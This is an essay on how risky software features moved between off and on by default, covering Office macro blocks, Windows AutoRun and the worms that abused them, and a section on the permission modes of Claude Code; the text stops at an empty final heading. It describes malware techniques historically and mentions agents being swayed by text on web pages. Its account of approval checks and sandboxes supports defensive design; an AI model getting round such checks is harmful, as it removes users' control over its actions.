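# How risky software features moved between off by default and on by default, and what that suggests for AI agent permissions

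## Default settings and the steps between off and on

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel and its other Office programs would by default block macros, small programs embedded in documents, in files from the internet. The company withdrew the block in the first week of July and restored it later that month (The Hacker News, 2022). Office could run or block macros throughout this period, and Microsoft was changing which of these happened for users who had never opened the settings menu.

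A default setting is the state a feature is in when the user has made no choice. Every feature with a switch has one, even if nobody at the company thought about it, because the program has to start in some state. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature stays on until the user turns it off. People often confuse these terms, since a person can "opt out" of being tracked or of being left alone, and the law professor Lauren Willis (2014) avoids them for that reason in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* They are clear enough when they describe the feature rather than the person.

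Defaults matter because most people keep them. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) reports that fewer than 5% of several hundred Word users had changed any settings. If a company ships a risky feature switched on to a hundred million computers, and their owners behave like Spool's users, about 95 million machines will run it, many for people who have no use for it and don't know it is there. An attacker who finds a way to abuse the feature can then expect it to work nearly everywhere. But makers also have a reason to ship useful features switched on, because those that ship switched off go mostly unused. Turning off a feature that people already rely on also breaks or slows legitimate work.

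Security agencies now demand this of manufacturers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* contains joint guidance from October 2023 by the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI and their counterparts in a dozen other countries. The guidance defines a "secure by default" product as one that resists common attacks at no extra charge and without any action by the customer. It also says that manufacturers often switch features on to make products easier to use. Customers who never needed those features still get the extra exposure.

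### Eight steps

Off and on are the ends of a scale. From the most closed to the most open, the steps are roughly these:

- Removed: the maker has taken the feature out of the product. Microsoft plans this for VBScript, an old scripting language that comes with Windows.
- Blocked: the default stops the action, and the warning has no button that runs it anyway. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a banner of this kind; to get past it, the user has to open the file's Properties window and tick "Unblock".
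- Off but available: nothing happens until the user turns the feature on. Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen, saves none until the user opts in, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*.
- One-click override: the program holds the feature back but shows a warning that the user can dismiss, and so run the feature, with a single click. Office's older banner had an "Enable content" button.
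- Permission prompt: the program stops and asks, and the action waits for an answer. Browsers do this before a website can use the camera.
- On with containment: the feature runs without asking, but only within limits on what it can reach. A browser runs a page's JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and keeps the script away from the files on the disk.
- On without limits: the feature runs with access to everything the user's own account can reach. VBScript files run this way on a Windows machine where the language is still switched on.
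- On with no visible switch: the feature runs, and the ordinary settings offer no way to stop it. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2013) record the removal of the browser's "Enable JavaScript" checkbox.

Nothing runs at first with either a block or a feature that is off by default. An opt-in feature stays on once the user enables it, while a block applies again to each new file or action. A blocked action is still possible, and Microsoft's page lists half a dozen legitimate ways around its macro block, including signing the macro or saving the file to a trusted folder.

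An override and a permission prompt each take one click, but they have different effects when the user does nothing. With the old Office banner, a user could ignore the warning and read the document with its macros off. A permission prompt stops the work until the user answers, which gives them a reason to approve that is unrelated to safety.

The scale is slightly inconsistent because its last step changes the user's control over a feature without changing the feature's power. Firefox no longer has a checkbox for JavaScript, but JavaScript runs inside the same containment as before. Mozilla's *Forum Response* explains how to find the remaining JavaScript switch in about:config, an advanced page that opens only after users click through "I'll be careful, I promise!"

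A single feature can move through most of these settings. Microsoft's *Prepare your VBA projects for VBScript deprecation in Windows* (2025) sets out three phases. VBScript stays on by default until 2026 or 2027, then becomes off by default but still available, and is finally removed at a date Microsoft has not fixed. Its removal will break Office macros that call VBScript files. Many macros also use VBScript's tool for matching patterns in text, and Microsoft has built a replacement into Office so that those macros can keep working.

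### Scope

Every default also has a scope, meaning the files, users, countries and installations it applies to. The Office block covers only files that carry the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. Files that Microsoft's OneDrive has synchronised to the computer do not have this tag, and neither do files on disks in the older FAT32 format. The block exists only in Office for Windows, so it does not affect the Mac, phone and browser versions.

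The block also reached customers at different times, because Microsoft releases Office updates through several channels, some faster than others. It began to arrive in the main channel on 27 July 2022 and in the slowest on 10 January 2023, while Project, the planning program, got it only in August 2024. For just over two years, only some Office installations blocked internet macros.

Companies have not always kept existing users' choices when settings changed. Microsoft let macros keep running in any document for which the user had pressed "Enable content" before the change. In 2013, Mozilla removed the JavaScript checkbox and reset the setting for everyone who had used it, so people who had deliberately turned JavaScript off found it on again.

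Default settings differ between countries mainly where the law differs. European and British rules require consent before some kinds of data collection, so the same product may need users' consent in one country but not in another. However, Willis cites a study that found widespread noncompliance with those rules.

A default reversal is a maker's decision to change a default setting in either direction. Often it moves only one of these boundaries. Microsoft's 2022 macro block, for example, did not affect macros that an accountant wrote and opened on the same office computer.

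### The default on paper and the setting in use

A default is the last thing a program consults. When Office opens an internet document with macros in it, it looks first at whether the file is in a trusted folder, next at whether a trusted publisher signed the macros, then at any policy from an administrator, and then at whether the user has enabled this same file before. The default decides only if none of those has settled the matter. (Versions sold for a one-off price take the steps in a slightly different order.)

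An administrator's policy is a managed setting, which an organisation fixes for its users and which can be stricter or looser than the default. Companies could already block internet macros by policy before 2022, and the new default made no difference to those that had configured the policy. However, Microsoft offers such policies only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, so a small firm on the business edition depends much more on Microsoft's defaults. The software maker can also limit what administrators can turn on. Recall is absent by default from computers that an organisation manages, and Microsoft lets administrators allow it there but not start saving snapshots on a user's behalf.

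User clicks can also make the setting in use differ from the default. Macros were officially off by default before 2022 too, under a setting Microsoft called "Disable all macros with notification". But the notification included an "Enable content" button, and pressing it once made the file a trusted document, whose macros then ran without another prompt. Users who pressed the button every time therefore had macros on in practice, despite the default.

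Software makers have their own interest in which setting people end up with. Willis calls a default "sticky" when people stay in it but would leave if they understood it, and "slippery" when people leave it but would be better off staying. Willis argues that the outcome depends largely on whether the firm likes the default. A firm gives customers reasons to stay in a default it favours, and works just as hard to get them out of one that somebody else has imposed and that hurts its business. Willis was writing about laws that set defaults for tracking consumers, whereas a software company that sets its own default can choose the one it wants. The argument still applies when a company has given way to critics or regulators and switched off something it would have preferred to leave on.

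### AI agents and permission modes

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions itself, such as running commands or editing files, whereas a chatbot only tells a person what to do. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can rewrite a software project's files, run commands on the user's computer and reach the network. Like macros, these abilities are useful and almost always harmless, but they can destroy or leak whatever the user's account can reach. Someone has to decide which of them work before the user has made a choice, and the 2023 guidance from the security agencies explicitly applies to makers of AI systems too.

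Claude Code's permission mode determines which actions run freely, which go through a check and which need the user's approval. The three most important modes are Manual, auto and bypass. In Manual mode the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. By default it blocks some kinds, such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses or deploying to a live system. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In bypass mode nearly every action runs without approval or a check.

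The permission mode controls whether the agent asks before it acts. A sandbox is a separate control that uses the operating system to restrict what a command can access once it runs. A user can combine a permissive mode with a tight sandbox, and Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only inside an isolated environment.

Auto mode has no obvious place on the scale from removed to always on, because it seeks approval from something other than the user. It is looser than a prompt if the user would have read the prompt carefully, and possibly tighter if the user would have approved everything.

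The other terms apply to AI agents with little change. The starting mode has a scope. In current versions of Claude Code, an ordinary terminal session starts in auto mode, while a script that runs the agent unattended starts in Manual, where any action that needs approval fails unless somebody has approved it in advance. Users who had already set a different mode in their personal settings keep it. As with other software, the built-in default applies only when neither the command line nor a settings file specifies a mode. Administrators can forbid auto mode or bypass mode.

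A default has to cover more for an agent than for a macro. A macro does what its author wrote, so Office needs one rule for it. An agent chooses its actions as it works, sometimes influenced by text it has just read on a web page, so nobody can list them all beforehand. A single permission mode therefore places different actions at different steps between off and on. In Manual mode, the agent reads a project's files without asking but asks before changing them. Even in bypass mode, the software by default asks the user before running a command that it recognises as deleting their whole home directory.

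### Kinds of evidence

The evidence consists of release notes, support pages, company announcements and press reports. These can establish what a default was on a given date, whom it applied to, and what reason the maker gave. The evidence about reasons is weaker. For example, Mozilla's release notes don't explain why the JavaScript checkbox is missing. According to a support answer, Mozilla wanted simpler options and fewer users who broke their browser by accident, but neither kind of document can show whether that was the full reason.

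Counts of infections, or of malicious files in circulation, before and after a default is reversed can help show whether the change did any good. They come from real attacks on real machines, which is a strength, but a great deal else changes in the same months. Attackers may also move to another route after one has closed, and a count that follows only the closed route will then overstate the benefit.

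Controlled experiments avoid that problem by giving different people different defaults or prompts and comparing what they do. They can test whether people keep the default, whether they read a warning, and how quickly they stop paying attention to a prompt they see many times, which is called habituation. Experiments are less realistic, though, because a volunteer rarely has as much to lose as someone working on their own files.

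There is also a record of what AI agent products allowed at each date, how often users approved what the agent proposed, and what went wrong. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one concerns agents directly, but it covers a few years, compared with three decades for macros. Much of it comes from the companies that sell the agents and choose their defaults.

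## Office macros, 1995 to 2026

Office macros automate tasks that people would otherwise do by hand. *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Christman, Kolencik and colleagues, 2002), a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of printing only the current page in Word 2000, which took four clicks through the menus because there was no button for it. A user could record the four clicks as a macro, attach it to a toolbar button, and print the page with one click from then on. Word wrote the code itself, in a language called Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), so the user didn't need to know how to program.

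Companies build much larger things with VBA. Microsoft's security bulletin *Malformed Excel or PowerPoint Document Can Bypass Macro Security* (2001) describes macros that format a document, copy files to the network and email copies out for review. Others move data between Office programs. Doing without VBA meant losing these macros and other parts of Office. According to the Redmond Magazine column *Locking up the Office* (2003), the Access database program would not install without VBA, and users also lost various wizards and add-ins. The columnist guessed that thousands of other Office users had never written a macro or used a tool that relied on one, so macros brought them only risk.

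### How a document spreads a virus

Most macros run when the user clicks something, but Office also lets them run automatically on certain events, such as opening the document. Christman and colleagues regard these automatic events as the crux of the problem because the user only has to open a file. The macro then runs with the user's permissions. Microsoft's *Malformed Word Document Could Enable Macro to Run Automatically* (2001) lists possible damage ranging from changing files to reformatting the hard drive. A macro could also lower Word's macro security setting, so that macros in the next malicious document would run without a warning.

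When a user opens an infected document, a macro virus typically copies itself into Normal.dot, a template that Word loads with every document. The virus then runs whenever the user opens or creates a document. It can also email the infected file to everyone in the user's Outlook address book, so each recipient gets it from somebody they know.

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in 1995. It infected Word documents and did little except copy itself. Word could then store macros only in templates, so early attackers sent templates that looked like ordinary documents. *Microsoft Office XP/2003 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Sovereign, 2005), an NSA guide, notes that Office programs before Office 97 had no mechanism to disable macro code, so macros ran without restriction.

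Melissa followed in March 1999, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. It infected Word documents and emailed itself around the world, even though Office by then warned users about macros. Melissa became so well known that Redmond Magazine later called it the first macro virus, although Concept was four years older.

### From a prompt to a silent block

The table shows how each version handled an emailed document containing an unsigned macro. A digital signature identifies who signed a macro and shows whether the code has changed since. Most viruses were unsigned.

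| Version | Default treatment of the macro | What the user had to do to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Before Office 97 | Runs | Open the document |
| Office 97 | Permission prompt | Click to enable it |
| Word 2000 | Block, with no notice | Lower the security level and reopen the file |
| Excel 2000 | Permission prompt | Click to enable it |
| Office XP and 2003 | Block, with no notice | Lower the security level and reopen the file |
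| Office 2007 | Off, with a notice | Click the notice and enable it in a dialog box |
| Later versions, to 2022 | Off, with a notice | Click "Enable Content" |
| Office for Windows since July 2022 | Block, with a notice | Tick "Unblock" in the file's Properties window |

Office 97 showed a dialog box when a document contained macros. The user could open the document with macros on, open it with them off, or not open it. Christman and colleagues list several faults in this design. Harmless macros, including the user's own, set off the same warning as viruses, so people saw it often and stopped paying attention. Users could also tick a box to turn off all future warnings, and administrators could not prevent this. The Melissa virus did not need to bypass the warning, because it reached people who had turned it off or ignored it.

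Microsoft conceded in a support article, *OFF97*, that Office 97 lacked the architecture to protect users fully, and advised anyone worried about security to upgrade. For those who couldn't, the only sure way to stop VBA macros was to delete or rename one of Office's program files, which disabled Access completely and broke some of Excel's built-in functions.

Office 2000 introduced macro signatures and three security levels. Low ran every macro without asking. Medium showed a prompt for each file, much like Office 97, but without the tick-box that turned the prompt off. High disabled unsigned macros without telling the user. If a macro was signed by an unfamiliar source, High showed a prompt, and the user could run the macro only by agreeing to trust everything that source signed in future. Administrators could fix the level for everyone in an organisation.

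Sources disagree about the default macro security level in Office 2000. Christman and colleagues give it as High for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as does O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security*, an extract from a book on malicious code. Microsoft's own articles show that the default differed between programs. Its support article *What Is a Digital Certificate?* explains that Microsoft set Word 2000 to High because there were more Word viruses, and its 2001 bulletin on Word confirms that only macros from trusted signers ran by default. Microsoft's *XL2000* gives the default for Excel 2000 as Medium.

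According to the Excel article, a security update for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, automatically switched Excel's level to High. This may be how the confusion arose, since anyone who checked Excel on an updated computer could easily have taken High for the original setting.

Microsoft didn't explain why Excel's default started lower than Word's, but Excel 4.0 macros were a problem that Word didn't have. Many workbooks used these macros, which are written in a language older than VBA. Nobody could sign them, and at the High setting Excel wouldn't open a workbook that contained one. Microsoft acknowledged in another support article that some of Excel's own add-ins contained this kind of code. A High default would have kept some users from opening their files at all, instead of only disabling the macros.

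Office XP raised Excel's default macro security level to High, and Office 2003 kept it there. Sovereign gives High as the default for both versions, and the University of Houston's 2004 help page, *How do I disable Macros in Microsoft Office?*, confirms it for every Office 2003 program. High now effectively blocked any unsigned macro, whether it came from a stranger or a colleague, except for code in the folders for installed templates and add-ins, which Office trusted by default.

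The High security level could baffle people who relied on macros. According to the Excel article, clicking a button in a workbook might produce a message that macros were disabled or that Excel could not find the macro. A macro attached to an event didn't run, and no message appeared. Microsoft's remedy was to change the level to Medium or Low. That fixed the workbook but also loosened the setting for every other workbook the user opened, including malicious ones.

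### The 2007 redesign

Office 2007 replaced the levels with a settings window called the Trust Center. Documents now opened immediately with their macros off, and a strip across the top called the Message Bar displayed a notice that Office had disabled something. Users who wanted the macros clicked the bar and enabled them in a dialog box.

Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* gives the company's reasons. Administrators had to choose between disabling risky features, which reduced productivity, and leaving them on, which invited attacks. Most administrators compromised by having Office warn the user about each document and wait for an answer before opening it. Most users dismissed the warning to get on with their work, and they treated files from the internet the same as files from colleagues.

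Microsoft drew four principles from this: features should be secure by default, Office should avoid asking questions users might not be able to answer, it should reduce threats without removing functions, and organisations should be able to adjust the settings.

Office 2007 replaced a permission prompt with a notice that users could ignore, so nobody had to approve macros just to read a document. It was safer for organizations that had been using the Medium macro security setting.

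Microsoft's overview criticises the prompts that people saw at Medium, but the default in Office 2003 was High. The overview includes a table that matches the old settings to the new ones. To reproduce High in Office 2007, an administrator had to choose warnings for digitally signed macros only, while to reproduce Medium, the administrator could leave the new settings alone. By Microsoft's mapping, the default had therefore moved from High to Medium. Someone who had never touched the settings could not run an unsigned macro from a stranger in Word 2003, but could in Word 2007 after a few clicks.

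So the 2007 change made Office less safe for people who had kept the default and safer for people who had already left it. The overall effect depends on how many were in each group. Microsoft wrote that most administrators had taken the middle course, but it gave no figures and did not cover home users, who had no administrator to lower the level for them. The new design also let people who needed macros enable them in one document and keep the protection for the rest, whereas under High they might have lowered the level for everything.

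The second principle was the weak point. Office 2007 asked users less often and at a better moment, but they still had to decide, and nothing suggests that they had become better at judging macros. An attacker could give them a reason to say yes, for example by writing in the document that its contents would appear only after they enabled macros. Later versions made it easier to say yes by putting an "Enable Content" button on the bar itself.

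Office 2007 also introduced trusted locations, folders whose documents run macros without any notice. By default a trusted location had to be on the user's own disk, and Office never allowed certain folders, such as the one where Outlook keeps attachments. Microsoft was already sorting documents by where they came from, but outside trusted locations the default treated a colleague's spreadsheet and a stranger's attachment alike.

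### The 2016 policy and the Mark of the Web

In March 2016 Microsoft added a policy to Office 2016 that let administrators block macros in files from the internet, with no button for users to override it. Microsoft's security team was reporting at the time that 98% of the Office-targeted threats it detected used macros, though that figure did not measure successful infections. Customers using Office 2013 requested the same policy more than any other feature, and Microsoft added it to that version in September.

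The policy relies on the Mark of the Web, a hidden tag that Windows stores with a file to record the zone it came from. Zone 0 is the user's own computer, 1 is the organisation's internal network, 2 is a list of trusted sites, 3 is the internet and 4 is a list of restricted sites. Windows normally adds the tag only for zones 3 and 4. Ticking the "Unblock" box removes it. The tag records nothing about what a file contains, so the policy treats a supplier's harmless order form the same way as a virus.

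The policy was off by default, as the security company Sophos pointed out in early 2022, so for six years only organisations whose administrators turned it on had the block. Everyone else had the Message Bar's one-click warning. Only the policy was new in 2016. The Message Bar was already nine years old, although SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Temporary Rollback of Macro Blocking Feature* dates the warning to that year.

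### The block of 2022

Microsoft started with the oldest macros in 2022, announcing in January that Excel would restrict Excel 4.0 macros by default. These had been a gap in the defences since the 1990s, because the warning in Office 97 did not cover them.

On 7 February the company announced the larger change. Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio would block VBA macros in files from the internet, and the new banner would have a "Learn More" button instead of "Enable Content". Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer explained that Office had shown a bar to warn people, but "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button", as quoted by the technology news site Thurrott. Attackers sent files to people who enabled the macros without knowing what they did. Microsoft had made the same complaint in its 2007 overview about the prompts that the bar replaced.

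The block started to reach customers on 12 April, through a preview version of the main release channel. According to the news site The Stack, Microsoft scheduled the main channel for 6 June and slower channels for between July 2022 and January 2023.

On the morning of 6 July, a user named Vince Hardwick commented under the February announcement to ask whether Microsoft had rolled the change back, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*. Angela Robertson of Microsoft confirmed the rollback and apologised that it had started before the company told anyone. SecurityWeek describes an administrator, who may have been Hardwick, noticing the rollback while writing guidance for employees. The only official notice was a message to administrators, which Neowin's *Microsoft strangely backtracks on decision to block Office macros by default* reported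 came after customers had begun to notice.

The reversal dismayed security researchers. Shane Huntley of Google's Threat Analysis Group called it a "sad decision" and argued that blocking macros would do far more against real threats than any number of blog posts about them, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns*. Microsoft then said that the withdrawal was temporary, that it was making changes "to enhance usability", and that it remained committed to the new default.

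Microsoft said it withdrew the block because of feedback, which it didn't describe. Neowin mentions complaints about how many steps organisations had to take to use macros they trusted, and TechSpot suggests that many people didn't understand why their macros had stopped working. Microsoft's announcement on 20 July is better evidence of what the feedback was. Microsoft said then that the block was returning and that it had clarified its instructions on the options for different situations. Its two examples, in the update that Sophos reproduces, were files on SharePoint and files on a network share.

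### Why shared files caused trouble

Companies commonly keep spreadsheets on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing an organisation's files on a private website, or on a network share, a server folder that employees open from their own computers. Windows can wrongly classify either location as part of the public internet.

Suppose an accountant needs a workbook with macros from the company's SharePoint site. If they choose "Open in Desktop App", the file gets no Mark of the Web, and Excel offers the old "Enable Content" button. If they download it through a browser and Windows places the site's address in the internet zone, the browser adds the mark and Excel blocks the macros. A colleague whose computer synchronises the folder automatically doesn't run into this block.

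Macros on network shares could be harder to unblock. If an employee reaches the server by its numeric address instead of its name, Windows can place it outside the internal network, and Office then blocks macros in every file there. The "Unblock" box may be missing from the Properties window, or ticking it may have no effect, so the employee can't fix the problem file by file. Somebody has to add the server to the trusted sites or to the internal network zone, and Microsoft warns that making a location a trusted site also gives it extra permissions unrelated to Office.

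Other remedies also had drawbacks. A company could sign its macros, as Microsoft recommends, but then every macro signed with the same certificate would run, and the trust would extend to all of Windows. Signing did not help with Excel add-ins from the internet, because of a change Microsoft had made in 2016. Macro-enabled templates had to be handled differently depending on whether they were on the user's computer or on a server.

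Organisations that had mapped their macros beforehand could deal with all of this, and Microsoft advises administrators to do that mapping with each department. Those that had not done so found out in June, when their spreadsheets stopped working. The compatibility problems mostly affected internal files, which the block was not meant to stop.

### The return, and the position in 2026

A week after the announcement, Microsoft began rolling out the block to the main channel again. The promised improvement in usability seems to have been better wording, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Office is now blocking macros by default* observed. Microsoft rewrote one page for users and another for administrators, and its announcement mentioned no change to the block itself. If only the instructions needed improving, Microsoft could have published new ones without withdrawing the protection. The pause may also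 have given organisations time to prepare, although Microsoft did not cite that as a reason.

Microsoft extended the block to Publisher, its page-layout program, in February 2023, and later to Project. By default, Office for Windows now blocks macros in files tagged as coming from the internet. In other files, users can still run unsigned macros by clicking "Enable Content" in the Message Bar, unless an administrator has chosen a stricter setting. The 2022 block is narrower than the High level in Office 2003, which stopped unsigned macros from colleagues too. It is also less confusing, because a banner explains why the macro did not run.

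Microsoft has since turned off ActiveX controls by default too, first in Office 2024 and then in the subscription version in 2025. These controls are small components of a document, such as buttons and forms, that can run their own code. They had set off the same warnings as macros since the 1990s. In 2007 Office asked users by default before loading them, as Microsoft's *Security policies and settings in the 2007 Office system* records, but it loaded a control without asking if the control's maker had marked it as safe and the document contained no macros. Unlike the macro block, the new default does not depend on the Mark of the Web, so it also applies to files that never left the company. Users can turn the controls back on in the Trust Center.

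## Windows AutoRun, 1995 to 2011

AutoRun was a Windows feature that started a program as soon as the user inserted a disc. Microsoft introduced it in Windows 95 to make software on CDs easier to install. It could run a malicious program with less action from the victim than a malicious macro, which requires the victim to open a document. Microsoft later extended a version of the feature to USB drives, then withdrew it from them between 2009 and 2011, after worms had used it to spread.

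### A text file on a disc

When a user inserted a CD, Windows 95 looked on it for a text file called AUTORUN.INF. The file needed only three lines: a heading, the name of the program to start, and the name of a picture to use as the drive's icon. Windows then started the program without asking the user.

*Building AutoPlay-Enabled CD-ROM Titles and Games* (St. John and Camp, 1994) told developers that Microsoft wanted CDs to be almost as easy to use as game cartridges. Under Windows 3.1, someone who bought a game on CD had to read the instructions, find the Run command, enter the right drive letter and installer name, and hunt for the game's icon the next time they wanted to play. Microsoft also gave developers a commercial reason to adopt AutoRun. According to its *Creating an AutoRun-enabled CD-ROM Application*, a CD product could not carry the Windows 95 logo without it.

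St. John and Camp advised developers to open with a small screen that had a Cancel button, because people would sometimes insert the wrong disc. The disc's developer therefore decided whether to ask the user. In Windows itself, the user's only control at that moment was to hold down the Shift key while inserting the CD, which stopped AutoRun.

Having AutoRun on by default was reasonable for CDs in 1995. Most came from a factory, and nobody could add a file to one afterwards. Anyone who put an installer disc in the drive probably wanted to run the installer, so AutoRun only saved them a few steps.

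Windows did not use AutoRun for floppy disks, which anyone could write to, but the main reasons were practical rather than security-related. Raymond Chen of Microsoft wrote in 2009 that detecting floppies would have been a lot of work for little benefit. Chen added that nobody wanted the drive to spin up whenever they inserted a disk, and that people would have thought they had a virus. According to Microsoft's documentation, AutoRun in Windows 2000 was still off by default for removable and network drives and on for CDs.

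### AutoPlay and the extension to USB drives

AutoRun and AutoPlay are easy to confuse, partly because Microsoft's 1994 article used the name AutoPlay for what the company later called AutoRun. From Windows XP onwards they were separate features. AutoRun starts a program on the disc that is named in a text file there. AutoPlay looks at what is on a disc or drive and shows a menu of things to do with it, such as playing the music or opening the folder. The programs in that menu are normally already on the computer.

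The first version of Windows XP ignored Autorun.inf files on removable drives, according to Microsoft's *Creating an AutoRun-Enabled Application*. Service Pack 2, a free update released in 2004, let an Autorun.inf file on a USB drive add its own program to the AutoPlay menu. Whoever wrote the file chose the entry's wording and icon, and Windows put the entry at the top of the list and selected it by default. Microsoft's *Autorun.inf Entries* describes these rules but gives no reason for the change, noting only that removable drives "until now did not have" this support.

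A malicious program on a USB stick usually needed one click to run, and people made that click anyway to get at their files. For an ordinary USB stick on XP with Service Pack 2, Microsoft's documentation describes a menu entry that the user had to accept. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, a January 2009 alert from the US government's computer security team, warns that a program could also start when the user clicked the drive's icon in Windows Explorer to see the files. But press reports often described USB drives as running programs with no prompt at all, as The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* did in 2011.

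Windows XP still started a CD's program immediately, but Vista made the default stricter by listing the program in the AutoPlay menu instead.

### Conficker and the other worms

USB drives lack the protection that made AutoRun tolerable on CDs, because any computer can write to them. A worm on an infected computer copies itself and an Autorun.inf file to any USB drive plugged into that computer. When the drive is plugged into another computer, the file prompts the user there to run the worm. Panda Security dates the start of these infections to 2005, when USB drives became popular. The Register names Conficker, Taterf and Rimecud as malware families that owed much of their prominence to AutoRun.

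The first version of Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, did not use AutoRun. It spread over networks through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report by The Rendon Group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A second version, released in late December 2008, could also use AutoRun to spread by USB drive. This method did not depend on the flaw, so the worm could now infect computers that had the fix.

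Conficker's Autorun.inf file looked like garbage, according to Panda, but it worked. It added an entry to the AutoPlay menu called "Open folder to view files", the same name as Windows' own harmless option. *Improvements to AutoPlay*, an April 2009 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, shows both entries in the same menu. The top one ran the worm and the lower one opened the folder. In the post, Cohen, a program manager at Microsoft, conceded that even a knowledgeable person who avoided untrusted software could easily choose the wrong one. A permission prompt can only protect users who can tell what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when an attacker can write part of the prompt.

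The worm infected millions of computers. Manchester City Council in England said its outbreak in early 2009 cost about £1.5 million, and banned USB drives because it believed one had brought the worm in.

### An off switch that did not work

US-CERT found that administrators could not fully turn AutoRun off with the managed setting that Windows provided for it. Microsoft's documentation said that the setting's strictest value disabled the feature on every type of drive, but with that value Windows could still run a program from a drive when the user clicked on its icon. US-CERT recommended a workaround, a registry change that made Windows ignore Autorun.inf files altogether.

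Microsoft had already corrected the fault in Vista through its ordinary updates in July 2008, but XP users had to find and install the repair by hand until 24 February 2009, when the company began sending it to them automatically. According to Microsoft's security advisory (2009), the repair made the off switch work but did not turn anything off. People who had never changed the setting were therefore as exposed as before.

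### The reversal, 2009 to 2011

In late April 2009, Microsoft announced that Windows 7, then in testing, would by default no longer show AutoRun entries for USB drives, and that Vista and XP would get the same change later. AutoPlay would still offer the programs already on the computer. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) attributed the change to a marked increase since the start of the year in malware that abused the existing default, with Conficker the best-known example. Cohen reported that, in data from Microsoft's security product for businesses, malware able to spread through AutoRun made up 17.7% of infections in the second half of 2008, more than any other category. That figure includes infections that arrived by other routes, since most of these worms could spread in several ways.

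Cohen argued for removing the entry rather than improving its label because Windows could not determine whether the manufacturer, the drive's owner, or a worm had written it.

Readers of Cohen's post raised compatibility problems. Some mobile internet modems came as USB sticks that installed their own driver through AutoRun, and one reader pointed out that buyers would now have to open the drive and pick the right file from several with obscure names. Another had clients who wanted software to install itself from a USB stick. Several asked for a switch to turn the feature back on. One suggested still allowing AutoRun for digitally signed programs, but another noted that a signed program could start an unsigned one. Microsoft did not adopt the signature proposal, and told device makers to expect that people would browse the drive and start the software themselves.

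Microsoft released the update for XP and Vista on 25 August 2009, but only on its Download Center, where users had to look for it. If they behaved like the Word users in Spool's survey, few would have looked. *Autorun and Windows 7* (2010), a post on the antivirus company ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity, called AutoRun Microsoft's longest unpatched vulnerability and criticized Microsoft for treating an obvious vulnerability as an optional download.

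On 8 February 2011 Microsoft moved the AutoRun update to Windows Update. Shostack (2011), who worked on security at Microsoft, called it an "Important, non-security update" in *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*. Shostack explained that the company used the word "vulnerability" for accidents, whereas AutoRun worked as Microsoft had designed and documented it. This distinction mattered little to people whose computers had a worm. It also can't explain the delay, because Microsoft eventually installed the update automatically without reclassifying it as a security fix.

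XP users did not get the update automatically at first. A week later, F-Secure's *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2011) showed that Windows Update listed it as optional on XP, so most users would receive it only if they selected it. Microsoft called this a miscommunication, promised to change it within weeks, and did so on 22 February. From then on, computers with automatic updating switched on normally installed the update without any action by the user. Microsoft also published a tool for people who wanted the old behaviour back.

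### Discs, disguised drives and Stuxnet

The new default did not cover CDs and DVDs. XP still started their programs immediately, and Vista and Windows 7 still offered them in the menu. Microsoft later made a similar choice when it blocked macros only in files from the internet. In both cases it wanted to stop the dangerous uses and keep the legitimate ones, and it separated them by something Windows could easily check, the type of drive or the origin of the file.

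In 2009, Microsoft justified the exemption by saying that worms cannot write to CD-ROMs. That is true of factory-made discs but not of discs that people burn at home. A reader of Cohen's post named three malware families that put their files in the folder where Windows collects files to burn, so the user's next disc carried the infection. Shostack wrote in 2011 that Microsoft had not seen this kind of malware in the wild, which seems to conflict with the reader's list. Shostack argued more convincingly that a worm relying on discs would spread slowly, because people burn discs much less often than they plug in USB drives.

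Factory-made discs could also do harm. In 2005 it emerged that some Sony BMG music CDs used AutoRun to install hidden copy-protection software.

Some USB drives also counted as discs. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that certain drives identify themselves as CD drives, and that Windows has to accept this because the hardware determines the type. The best-known technology for this was U3. According to Shostack, companies that still needed AutoRun built U3 into their devices. The exemption for discs therefore reduced compatibility problems for manufacturers, but it also meant that an attacker able to prepare such a drive could still use AutoRun. A worm that only copied files to ordinary USB sticks could not, so the change did more against worms than against an attacker who had chosen a particular victim.

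Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, showed in 2010 that a USB drive could infect a computer without AutoRun. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, the small files that point to other files. F-Secure's *Update on Security Advisory 2286198* (2010) stresses that the malicious code could run as soon as Windows displayed the shortcut's icon, so opening the folder was enough. Turning off AutoRun and AutoPlay did not prevent this, and Microsoft issued an emergency fix.

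Some press reports, including Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) and Prince's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms* (2011), nevertheless list Stuxnet among the worms that abused AutoRun. This may be because an early version from 2009 used an Autorun.inf file. The version that became famous did not need one.

### Why XP users waited

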